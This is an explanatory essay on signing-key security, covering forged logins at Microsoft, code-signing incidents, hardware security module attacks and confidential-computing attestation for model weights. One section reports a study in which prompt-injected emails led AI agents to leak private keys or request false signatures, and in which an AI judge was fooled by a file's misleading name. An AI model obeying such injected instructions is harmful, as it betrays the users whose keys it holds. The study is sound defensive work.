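Most of the attacks described so far give an attacker access to someone else's account. The damage is limited to that person's permissions, and the employer can stop it by revoking the person's credentials. A leaked signing key is more dangerous because other systems use it to decide which credentials and programs are genuine. An attacker with a copy of a login service's key can forge a valid login for any account the service covers, even if the owner never lost a password or token, and one with a software company's key can publish programs in the company's name.

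### How a forged login passes every check

Large organisations usually have one service that checks passwords and tokens. It then gives the user a signed statement to present to other systems. For an engineer who wants to open a store of model weights, the statement might contain:

- Issued by: the company's login service
- User: engineer 4471
- Valid for: the weights store
- Logged in with: password and hardware token
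- Expires: 5 p.m. today
- Signature: a long number calculated from the lines above and the login service's private key

The store checks the signature with the login service's public key. It lets the engineer in if the signature matches the lines, the statement names this store and the time is before 5 p.m.

A thief with a copy of the private key can write the same lines and sign them with the same formula. The store's check uses only the lines, the signature and the public key. None of these depends on who signed, so the store cannot tell a forgery from a real statement by examining it.

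A thief with the signing key bypasses multi-factor authentication. The login service checks the PIN and the hardware token before it signs a statement, but the thief signs the statement without using the login service. The store's only evidence that a hardware token was used is the fourth line of the statement, which the thief wrote. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication protects 99.97% of the company's pairs of users and devices. That is good protection against stolen passwords, but even 100% coverage would not stop a forged statement, and neither would changing the engineer's password.

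The login service has no record of the forgery, but in the simple arrangement above, the store never checks for one.

### A key that outlived its retirement date

In May 2023 a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government began using forged logins to read email on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 until August 2024, and now calls it Antique Typhoon. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private experts. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

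The hacking group signed the logins with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but ran into technical difficulties. It replaced consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a major cloud outage linked to that process. Microsoft already had an automatic system for business accounts and planned to extend it to consumer accounts, but hadn't yet done so. It also had no alarm to alert the responsible teams to the age of the consumer keys.

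Retiring a signing key means that its owner stops signing with it and every system that checks signatures stops accepting it. By 2023 Microsoft's own systems were not supposed to be signing anything with the 2016 key, but the systems that received logins still accepted it, so the thieves could still use it.

A consumer key should not have given access to a government mailbox, and Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In September 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place, for customers whose applications served both kinds of account. An application that used this shared list had to check that the signature matched a listed key and that the key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft's code library made only the first check. When the company's email developers switched to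 the shared list in 2022, they assumed the library made both checks.

A year after it should have stopped working, the key therefore became able to open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The Board says the key could also have opened other applications, including some run by other companies. Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for email.

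### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security team saw something odd in its mail systems. The next day, a rule its staff had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts. The rule checked a log of access to individual mailboxes for unusual patterns. The intruders' logins looked normal, but the rule could still detect the intrusion because it examined what they did after logging in.

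The team investigated the alerts even though they could have been harmless and the rule had given false alarms before. It also had a log that most victims lacked. Microsoft supplied the log only with a premium licence, and the Board found that few if any of the other victims had bought one.

Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen a password or hacked a device. British investigators acted on its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be pointless. On 26 June Microsoft realised that the logins carried its signature but had not come from its login service. But the Board writes in its timeline that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

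The group began sending phishing emails to the same victims almost immediately after Microsoft disabled the key, which suggests it had lost its other way in. Disabling the key also helped the investigators, because no legitimate system was still using it and any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders.

### How the key got out

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of the theft, including that an insider copied the key when it was created and that an adversary had a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published the one it called most probable. According to that theory, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump) that wrongly included the key. Staff moved the dump to a debugging system on the ordinary corporate network. The group later took over an engineer's account that had access to that system.

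Soon after publishing this account, Microsoft realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not publish a correction until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about one.

Even then, Microsoft did not fully withdraw the theory. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure system through an operational error and that the group found it through the engineer's account. In *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises*, Uren (2024) argues that without the dump, the theory is only "theoretically possible". This seems right, because Microsoft has no evidence that the key left this way.

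The group did break into the engineer's account. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and the group had apparently compromised the engineer's computer before the purchase. Microsoft then issued credentials that let the compromised computer onto its network. Microsoft links this break-in to the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group. That is fairly weak evidence, since the 2023 intrusion might have gone unnoticed for a long time if the State Department hadn't detected it.

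Microsoft had not kept logs that could show how the key escaped. The Board recommends that cloud companies keep such logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. In April 2025 Microsoft was still describing its improvements as protection against the methods it suspected the group had used, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025). A company that doesn't know how a key escaped cannot be sure that the replacement is any safer. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

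The group had probably done something similar before. The Board reports that industry researchers connect it to the 2011 RSA breach.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft reported in its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) that it was creating, storing and automatically replacing its login-signing keys in hardware security modules. In April 2025 it announced that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which are designed to keep a program's memory hidden from the rest of the computer. Microsoft said that by November 2025 it had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign business logins. Its standard library was then checking more than 94% of the business login tokens used within the company. Other code presumably checked the rest, and a mistake like the one in the email system could happen again there.

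Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the company's security objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress, all by Microsoft's own assessment. The report's summary gives no newer figure for signing keys. The Board wanted CISA to check every year which protections the big cloud companies had adopted, and to publish the results.

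Replacing keys automatically, usually called rotation, limits how long a stolen key is useful. If a company replaces a key every 30 days and stops accepting the old one, a thief who takes it at a random moment has an average of 15 days to use it. If Storm-0558 did take its key in 2021, monthly rotation would have made the key useless long before May 2023. Rotation does much less against a thief who can steal each new key, so the company also has to store keys securely.

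The Board recommends other measures that help even while a thief has a working key. A provider can give each customer a separate key pair, so that one theft exposes only one customer. Oracle's cloud service requires this. A provider can also record every login it issues and reject any that are not on the list, as Google does where possible. This check would have exposed Storm-0558's forgeries immediately, but the Board notes that it doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Some providers also add a private detail to each genuine login and watch for logins without it, though a careful forger could copy the detail and evade this check.

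### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

Forging logins was already an established technique. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into many organisations through a tampered update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. In some of them, the intruders stole the signing key from the organisation's own login server and used it to forge logins to the organisation's cloud services. Each key opened only one organisation's accounts, so each theft did less damage than the theft of Microsoft's key.

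The update carried a valid SolarWinds signature, although the attackers did not need to steal the company's code-signing key. Uren explains that they had altered the software's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result, believing it was its own work. Storing a signing key in the best available hardware would not prevent this.

### What OpenAI lost in March and May 2026

The attack that reached OpenAI's Mac signing job in March began when attackers hijacked a developer's account and used it to publish two infected versions of the Axios library. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare*, from the news outlet Axios (unrelated to the library), reports that Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group. OpenAI blamed a mistake in the job's configuration. The job identified some outside code by a label that can later point to different code, instead of specifying one exact version,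 and it had no waiting period for newly published packages. Even a wait of a few days can help, because someone else may discover the malware first.

OpenAI began introducing waiting periods after March but had not finished when the TanStack attack came in May. The two employees' devices that picked up the malware did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

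It is easy to read these incidents as thefts of OpenAI's signing certificates. OpenAI's statements support something narrower.

| | March: Axios | May: TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | The Mac signing certificate and the material used to get Apple's approval | Signing certificates for Mac, Windows, iOS and Android |
| Shown to be stolen | Nothing | "Limited credential material", not further described |
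| Replaced as a precaution | The Mac certificate | The certificates for all four platforms |
| Known misuse | None | None |
| Announced date for full revocation on Macs | 8 May | 12 June |

The May incident looks somewhat worse than the March one because the attackers took credentials from code repositories that also held certificates, and OpenAI does not say whether they took any of the certificates. In March, OpenAI had a technical reason to think the malware had missed the certificate. The version numbers it published suggest that the Mac certificate it was replacing in May was the one it had introduced after the March incident.

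Criminals can impersonate AI companies without stealing their signing keys. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude Apps Use Trusted Software to Load Yoba Malware* (Waqas, 2026) describes fake apps that spread through GitHub and used legitimately signed programs to load hidden cryptocurrency-mining software. Such an app would be harder to spot if it were signed with OpenAI's own key.

Attackers can also target the companies that issue certificates. In July 2026, Antipov reported in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* that hackers had got into a system at DigiCert, one of these companies, through a screenshot in a support request. The article's headline refers to 75 stolen signatures and a new way round Windows' defences. A software developer could protect its own keys perfectly and still be exposed if thieves obtained a certificate in its name.

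### Revoking at once or waiting

OpenAI scheduled its first Mac certificate to be fully revoked on 8 May, 38 days after the malware ran. Old versions of its apps could keep working until then. The delay might seem far too long if a thief did have the certificate.

But OpenAI had already made the certificate much less useful. By default, a Mac opens a downloaded app only if it has both its developer's signature and *notarisation*, an approval from Apple. By 10 April, OpenAI had arranged to block new notarisations that used the old certificate. It also reviewed every existing notarisation made with it and found nothing unexpected. After that, a thief could still sign a fake ChatGPT app, but a Mac would refuse to open it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. Some users would override it, because fake apps often come with instructions for doing so.

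The delay was meant to spare users who had not yet updated. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complained that his Mac had moved OpenAI's coding app to the trash overnight. He had tried every fix ChatGPT suggested and wondered whether Apple and OpenAI were feuding. An Apple support engineer declined to speak for OpenAI but linked to its notice about the Axios incident.

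The choice depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a thief has the certificate, *L* the harm the thief would do during the delay, and *D* the extra disruption from revoking immediately. Immediate revocation is better when *pL* is greater than *D*, or in other words when

p > D / L

Suppose revoking at once would cost 400,000 users $10 each in lost time, so *D* is $4 million. If a thief could do $50 million of harm during the delay, OpenAI should revoke at once if it thinks the chance of theft is above 8%. If blocking notarisation reduces that harm to $10 million, the threshold rises to 40%. These figures are invented, but they show how blocking notarisation can make a delay reasonable when it would otherwise be reckless.

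By that reasoning, OpenAI was probably right in March to delay revoking the certificate, since it thought theft unlikely and had blocked the easiest way to misuse it. It also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it found any misuse, but that promise offers limited protection because people often discover misuse only after someone has been harmed.

An operator has much less room to delay revoking a leaked login-signing key than a leaked app-signing key. Forged logins work immediately, and users whose genuine logins stop working when the key is revoked can usually log in again within a minute. An app, however, may stay on a computer for years, and its owner may not know how to replace it.

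### A revocation that took 100 minutes

Browser makers can revoke trust in leaked keys within hours when this breaks almost nothing, as they did in October 2026. A researcher had obtained eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates for websites and software. Six of the keys were for websites, and anyone with them could have created a certificate for any site. Google received the report at 18:05 on 17 October and had blocked those six in Chrome by 19:45. Mozilla finished blocking all eight in Firefox just under three hours after receiving its own report.

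The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) explains why the block caused so little disruption. Chrome and several other browsers accept a website certificate only if it appears in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Those logs contained no website certificates issued with these keys, so there were no genuine sites to disrupt, and those browsers could not have accepted a forged certificate by default even before the block. The logs cover only website certificates, so they could not rule out misuse of the two software-signing keys.

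Other software took longer. The Go programming language, which many servers use, added the eight keys to a blocklist three days after the report. But The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) notes that a program rejects the keys only after its developers have rebuilt it, so a company that never rebuilds an old program stays exposed.

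The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) explains that eMudhra's signing keys were easy to guess, although they first appeared to have been stolen. While copying keys between hardware security modules, eMudhra's staff had used a script that cut each private key down to a single byte, which has only 256 possible values. The largest of the eight keys was 237 and the smallest was 4. The keys still produced valid signatures and passed two rounds of audits. eMudhra says the hardware modules themselves worked correctly.

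In November eMudhra revoked eight more issuing certificates, whose keys were full length. The same script had placed parts of those keys in an ordinary computer's memory, and the company could not show that it had followed its own rules in handling them. It had no evidence of theft. This time 195 certificates were affected, including 29 for eMudhra's own domains.

Revoking certificates for reasons other than a leak causes the same disruption. In *Sanctions force CAs to revoke TLS certs in Iran, Russia*, Cimpanu (2026) reports trouble at government agencies and banks after issuers revoked certificates held by organisations in countries under US sanctions.

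### Timestamps, public logs and short-lived keys

A software company can reduce the damage from revoking a leaked key by having an independent service add a signed timestamp to each release. If a thief later steals the key on 10 June, the company can revoke everything signed from that date on and leave earlier releases working, provided users' computers take timestamps into account. The thief cannot backdate malware without deceiving the timestamp service.

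This only works if the company knows when the key was stolen. If the thief might have had it since January, the company has to choose between revoking five months of genuine releases and trusting any malware signed in those months. Microsoft still could not date the theft of its 2016 key when the Board reported, so it would have faced this problem on a much larger scale. According to OpenAI's notices, revocation on Macs covers every app signed with the old certificate, whenever OpenAI signed it.

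A public log of software signatures would help a company find out when a leaked key was misused. The company could compare the log with its own list of releases and investigate any entry it did not recognise. Someone has to do that checking. Users' computers must also refuse software that is missing from the log, because otherwise a careful thief could avoid detection by not logging it. Apple's notarisation records gave OpenAI a private version of the same check. A log would not have exposed the SolarWinds update, because that update was on SolarWinds' own list of releases.

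Short-lived keys are meant to make revocation unnecessary. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, issues certificates that last ten minutes and records them in a public log. When a developer signs a release, the log records the time, and the key is useless for new releases once the certificate expires. Users can keep running the software for years because they can check in the log that it was signed within those ten minutes.

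A thief who copies such a key from an old backup gains nothing. But malware running inside the signing job, as it was at OpenAI in March, may be able to sign something during the ten minutes, or use the job's own identity to request another key. The signature would appear in a public record, but the company would have to notice the extra entry before its users installed the program.

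## Hardware that holds keys: security modules and secure processors

After Storm-0558, Microsoft moved its login-signing keys into hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM is designed so that nobody can take a key out of it. Anyone who wants a signature has to send the device a request, which the owner can record or refuse. The key can still be misused, because an HSM will sign malware just as it would a genuine app if the request comes from an account with permission to make it.

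Under PKCS#11, the most popular standard for sending commands to HSMs, an owner can mark a key as *sensitive*, meaning it should never leave the device unencrypted. A key marked *unextractable* should not leave even in encrypted form. Clulow's *On the Security of PKCS #11* (2003) quotes the standard's reminder that unextractable keys "can still be used as keys".

### Forged signatures from a key that never left

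In 2012 intruders put malware on one of Adobe's build servers, which turn source code into finished programs. The server could not read or manage Adobe's keys and could only request signatures from the company's signing service, according to an Adobe statement in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*. The intruders requested signatures on their malicious programs through the same procedure as genuine Adobe software, according to Adobe's account in SiliconANGLE (2012), and the service supplied them. Adobe confirmed that the private key had never left its hardware security module (HSM), which it kept in a physically secure facility, as Security Affairs' *Adobe Code Signing Certificate used to sign malware, who to blame?* reported.

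The HSM worked as promised, and the malware still carried a valid Adobe signature.

The HSM was still useful. Once Adobe shut down the signing service, the intruders could no longer sign code, whereas thieves with a copy of the key could have continued. Adobe could also date the misuse, so on 4 October it revoked the certificate for code signed after 10 July, which left its older software unaffected.

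| | Intruder copies the key | Intruder can only send requests to the HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the signing happens | Anywhere | On the owner's device |
| How the owner stops it | Gets everyone to stop trusting the key | Cuts off the account or machine sending requests |
| Record of what the intruder signed | None | The signing service's log, if it keeps one |
| Forgeries already made | Valid until revocation | Valid until revocation |

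In *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets*, Aumasson and Majeri (2024) warn that anyone who steals a permitted program's credentials can send unfiltered requests to an HSM. They suggest programming approval rules into the HSM itself. They work for a company that looks after cryptocurrency for banks, where a single forged signature can move a customer's money.

### Permitted commands that add up to a theft

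An HSM needs commands for creating keys, backing them up and moving them to other devices, and an attacker can try to misuse these commands. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) showed that valid commands sent in an unexpected order could break the policy an HSM was supposed to enforce.

One of their examples was a security module that banks used to protect the PINs of cash-machine customers. The policy was that no single bank employee should be able to learn a PIN. When a bank installed a new cash machine, the module printed two secret numbers, called shares, and two people carried them to the machine separately. Both ends then combined the shares into a key with an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

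1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

Someone who knows only one share learns nothing about the result, because the other share could be anything. But the module did not check that the two shares were different. A programmer could submit the same share twice:

1011 XOR 1011 = 0000

The answer is zero whatever the share is, so the programmer now had an all-zero key inside the module. Another command encrypted the bank's PIN key with a cash machine's key, so that machines could check PINs when the network was down. The programmer could run that command with the all-zero key instead, decrypt the PIN key on an ordinary computer, and use it to calculate any customer's PIN. One programmer could therefore defeat the bank's two-person procedure using only operations the module allowed.

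Bond and Anderson also found that letting users generate keys freely made guessing easier. The modules used DES, an old cipher with short keys, and finding one particular key took about 2⁵⁵ guesses. An attacker who needed only one key of the right type, no matter which, could have the module generate 2¹⁶ (65,536) of them and test each guess against all of them at once. This took only 2⁵⁵ / 2¹⁶ = 2³⁹ guesses, or a few days on a home computer in 2001. Modern keys are long enough to make this attack useless. With a 128-bit key, it would still take about 2¹¹¹ guesses.

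Clulow found similar problems in PKCS#11 itself. To export a key safely, an HSM *wraps* it, or encrypts it with a second key. The standard allowed an owner to let that second key decrypt ordinary data as well. A user could then have the HSM wrap a secret key, submit the result for decryption as if it were ordinary data, and get the secret key back in readable form.

Forbidding a key from having both of those permissions is not enough. A wrapped key carries no record of its permissions, so somebody could import the same key twice and give each copy a different one. Marking the secret key unextractable blocks the attack, because the HSM then will not wrap it. Clulow found two further attacks that worked even on unextractable keys. They used commands that make new keys from an existing one, and relied on the weakness of DES.

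*Attacking and fixing PKCS#11 security tokens* (2010) describes a program that determined how a device behaved, searched for a damaging sequence of commands and then tried it on the device. Of 17 commercial tokens, nine were vulnerable and the other eight had severely restricted functions.

Focardi and Luccio (2021) report in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud* that the standard's documentation still did not mention the wrapping attack. The standard did offer a partial defence, an optional setting that allows only specially trusted keys to wrap a given key, but the documentation did not explain how to manage the trusted keys. They argue that leaving the setting off makes the HSM pointless, since an intruder who can send it commands could extract the key.

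Focardi and Luccio propose dividing the HSM's users into three groups. Everyday applications can use every command but cannot manage the trusted keys. Key managers create those keys, and a security officer marks them as trusted. They proved, using software that checks proofs about security protocols, that an attacker who takes over an application cannot extract the protected keys. They also showed how to set up Amazon's cloud HSM service this way. The proof assumes that the key managers and the security officer follow the rules, so it doesn't cover a dishonest one. It also covers only the theft of keys, so the Adobe intruders could have done the same under this arrangement.

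A more thorough repair would attach a key's permissions to it when it leaves the device. *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) sets out a version of this with a formal proof. In October 2023, two decades after Clulow's paper, the PKCS#11 committee at OASIS, a standards organisation, was still discussing a draft of a new wrapping command.

### Bugs inside the device

An HSM is a small computer with its own software, and flaws in that software can make it insecure even when its commands are safe in principle. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports that researchers at Ledger, a cryptocurrency-wallet company, found 14 vulnerabilities in an HSM from an unnamed major vendor.

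The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the server containing the HSM but had no password for the HSM. They first studied their own device from the inside, using a feature that lets customers install extra programs. The device ran a 2009 version of Linux, and the program that handled outside messages had unlimited privileges. They then sent the device large numbers of slightly corrupted commands and looked for crashes. The bugs they found this way all involved memory corruption, in which a malformed message makes a program read or write the wrong part of its memory.

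One bug let them run their own code on the HSM without logging in. They could then copy its entire storage and recover the key that protected all the others, which let them read every secret on the device.

They also found a way around the check on software updates, which let them install a backdoor that survived later updates. The backdoor could make the HSM's random numbers predictable, letting an attacker work out any key the device later generated. It might also expose some existing keys, since ECDSA signatures depend on secret random numbers.

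The vendor fixed all the vulnerabilities in a firmware update. The update protects a device that nobody has attacked, but would not remove a backdoor already in place. An owner with reason to suspect a backdoor would need a new device and new keys.

Ledger tested only one model, and says that others may be much better or worse. HSMs are expensive and their owners keep them in secure places, so few researchers get to examine one, and outsiders have little evidence of how other models compare. Aumasson and Majeri, who had worked with three models over seven years, warned in 2024 that HSMs may still lack standard protections against memory-corruption attacks. Ordinary laptops have had these protections for many years.

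### Opening an Entrust HSM

In 2025 Google's security researchers disclosed flaws in nShield HSMs made by the American company Entrust, network appliances that are in effect servers with an HSM card inside. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, someone with physical access to the appliance could reach its internal components without leaving evidence of tampering. NVD's *CVE-2025-59702* describes a flaw that lets an attacker falsify the record of tampering, and NVD's *CVE-2025-59694* describes one that allows lasting changes to the firmware of a circuit board that manages the chassis.

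Tamper seals matter most when an HSM is out of its owner's sight, for example during delivery or in storage. If someone can open the box and close it again without leaving a trace, the owner can't rely on an intact seal as evidence that the device is safe to install.

In *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025), Entrust replies that the testers reached the appliance but not the card inside it or the keys on the card. The attack requires time alone with the device, and Entrust says its HSMs belong in physically secure rooms. It issued an update that blocks the USB port the testers used, and said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

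Entrust's first point matters, because this failure was much less serious than the one Ledger found. But its assurance covers reading or altering keys, not whether an altered appliance could misuse them by sending the card its own requests. The lack of reports is also weak evidence, because one of the flaws lets an intruder leave no trace.

Following the advice about secure rooms helps keep strangers away, but it doesn't stop a technician who has a pass. For a developer worried about insiders, that technician is one of the people the HSM was supposed to protect against.

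### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers who cannot test an HSM themselves usually look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. NIST, the US standards institute, lists four security levels and eleven areas of requirements, including physical security, user login, key management, self-tests and the manufacturer's development process. Level 1 requires little physical protection. Level 2 adds features that reveal tampering, such as seals, Level 3 requires the device to respond when somebody opens it, and Level 4 also covers attacks that manipulate its temperature or voltage.

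atsec (2019), a testing company, explains that laboratories check whether a product conforms to an international standard, following test methods from a companion standard. Another standard sets out how to measure resistance to side-channel attacks at Levels 3 and 4.

This kind of testing is good at catching a device that uses a weak cipher or lacks a required self-test, but it does not involve hunting for every bug or trying every sequence of permitted commands. For example, the IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest tamper-resistance level under an earlier version of the standard, as Anderson recounts in *Security Engineering*, but he and his students then spent about five years attacking it and found bugs. IBM fixed some of them in a later model. The flawed Infineon chips in older YubiKeys had also passed many evaluations.

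A certificate also doesn't cover whether the buyer's staff will use the protective settings or who will hold the passwords. It applies to a device with a defined boundary, so a certified card may sit inside a box that no laboratory tested.

Certificates also go out of date. NIST plans to move those issued under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list after 21 September 2026. This won't make the devices any weaker, but US agencies will no longer be able to rely on those certificates when choosing devices for new systems.

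### AI agents that can ask for signatures

Companies increasingly let AI agents sign code and documents, often with a key stored in an ordinary file that the agent can read. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) mentions an agent framework, OpenClaw, that revealed private keys less than five minutes after receiving such an email.

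Moving the key into hardware stops the agent from leaking it. But the agent still has permission to request signatures, so an attacker can get it to request one for something that shouldn't be signed. A well-written email may be enough to do this, whereas the Adobe intruders had to break into a server to make their requests.

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei, built a system with five layers:

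1. Only registered agents can contact the keystore.
2. Each conversation gets a short session, which records the user's instruction before the agent reads anything else.
3. Fixed rules limit what the agent may do and how many signatures it may request. If the user already knows which document needs signing, the system stores its *hash*, a short number calculated from the contents that changes if the contents change. It then refuses to sign anything with a different hash.
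4. A second AI model judges whether the request fits the user's instruction. If nobody has specified a document in advance, a person also has to approve the request.
5. The keystore makes the signature without releasing the key.

The researchers tested three AI models on attacks of three kinds, first without the protective checks and then with them.

| Attack | Where the key was in the first test | Success without the checks | Success with all five layers |
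|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the agent to sign a different document | Keystore | 22.2% of 72 attempts | 0% |
| Getting it to sign an extra document first | Keystore | 5.6% of 36 attempts | 0% |
| Getting it to reveal the key | Ordinary file | 22.2% of 36 attempts | 0% |

Sambrook and Sovio give a combined success rate of 18.1% without the checks, but only the first two rows are relevant to judging the hardware, because in those the key was already in the keystore. Attackers still got a false signature in 18 of those 108 attempts, or about 17%. In the third row, moving the key into the keystore stopped the theft because there was no longer a file to read.

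These rates do not measure how often real agents would misbehave. The researchers told the models to follow every instruction they came across, and left a fourth model out of the total because it fell for only one attack in 48. But even infrequent success would show that a keystore alone doesn't prevent misuse.

The zeros in the first two rows follow from the design, because a substituted document has a different hash and the system always rejects it. This works only if somebody has stored the correct hash where the attacker can't reach it. At Adobe, the intruders controlled the server that produced the finished programs, so a hash calculated there would have matched their malware.

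The AI judge was much less reliable. It blocked all 60 attempts when the attacker's file had an unrelated name, but none of 60 when the file was named as if it were the final approved version of the contract the user had asked for. The judge received the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its text.

Human approval is the remaining safeguard when nobody can specify the document in advance. When the user made an open-ended request to deal with an inbox, attacks succeeded in 87% of attempts on one model and 100% on another. The approval rule reduced both rates to zero, but no person reviewed the approval requests. The system blocked each one when the time for approval ran out, and in the tests with harmless requests it approved them automatically. The experiment shows that the system waits for an answer, but not that a busy employee would give the right one. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge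 that people who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without looking.

Most of the tests used software that imitates an HSM. The researchers also ran the system on one real security chip and found it slow. When 20 agents shared the chip, 67 of 100 signing requests failed, nearly all because their sessions expired while they waited.

### Deciding which server gets the key to the weights

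Before a rented server can run a model, it has to receive the key to the encrypted weights, so the developer needs a way to tell whether the server is safe.

Modern server processors offer a protected area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts its memory so that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that this separates three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

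The customer can check what is running in the protected area through *attestation*, a signed statement by the processor about its hardware and software. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer's key server sends the rented machine a fresh random number.
2. The software in the protected area creates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
3. The processor produces a report containing the random number, the new public key and a hash of the software. It signs the report with an attestation key that the manufacturer vouches for.
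4. The key server checks the signature, looks for the hash on a list of approved programs and makes sure the processor has its security updates.
5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt it.

Because large models run mainly on graphics processors, the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's version, which it calls confidential computing, gives the graphics processor its own attestation. The key server then also has to verify that the two processors are in the same machine.

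Attestation identifies the program but does not show whether it is secure, so an approved program with a bug that leaks the weights will pass every check.

### How TEE.fail forged attestations

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack that recovers attestation keys from Intel processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The set-up cost less than $1,000 using second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

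The attack exploits a trade-off in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier system for personal computers gave stronger protection but covered no more than 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a method that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same result. An observer cannot read the data but can recognise when it repeats. By watching for repeats while Intel's own software made a single signature, the researchers worked out the secret random number used to make it. As with the copied YubiKey, they then calculated the private key from that number.

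Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had targeted Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). TEE.fail, from the same team as WireTap, extended that attack to DDR5 memory and newer processors, so replacing an old server with a current one no longer prevented it. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected area on a recent AMD processor, despite a feature that AMD had added to hide encrypted data from software attacks.

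The researchers attacked Intel processors that had all their security updates and counted as fully trusted. With a stolen attestation key, they could sign a false report that any program was running in a protected area. In the procedure above, this report would pass the key server's check at step 4, and the server would send the attacker the key to the weights.

The researchers defeated Nvidia's protection as well as Intel's, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. They took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. The swap went undetected because they also controlled the Intel attestation that should have tied the two processors together. They could then run work on an unprotected graphics processor while passing Nvidia's check. The programs they tested included an interface for a large language model. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* notice lists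 training proprietary AI models among the uses of this kind of hardware.

### When data-centre staff are among the suspects

Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel says TEE.fail does not change its earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

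Both companies had drawn this line before TEE.fail, so it is not an excuse made after the event, and a chip maker can reasonably expect a data centre to control physical access to its servers. But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the company that runs the data centre, and that company decides who can reach the servers. Schneier describes the technology as able to keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customer computes. After TEE.fail, that is a fair description of protection from the provider's remote administrators, but not from a provider whose staff are willing to open the server.

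The attack requires both physical access and control of the server's software, because the researchers modified the operating system to send the right data past their device. A remote administrator could not do it alone. A technician who replaces faulty memory already has a reason to open the machine, but would also need control of its software, either through a colleague or during a repair. A government with power over the provider could order the provider's staff to install the device and modify the software.

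Locking the data centre only partly solves the problem, because the attacker can take an attestation key from a server they own. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, it will accept the attacker's too. The attacker still has to reach the key server over the network, but may never need physical access to the developer's machines.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that several cryptocurrency networks were adopting. One verifies that a processor is in a secure data centre, and the other accepts only processors on an approved list. An approved list would exclude the server in the garage. It helps less against a technician who has already extracted the key from a listed processor, because that key will work from elsewhere until somebody takes the processor off the list.

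A developer that considers its own staff possible attackers therefore has to control who opens its servers. For instance, it could require two people to be present at the rack and take a processor off the list if anyone has opened its server unsupervised. The developer cannot wait for a patch, because Intel has indicated that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

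## Limiting and splitting privileged access

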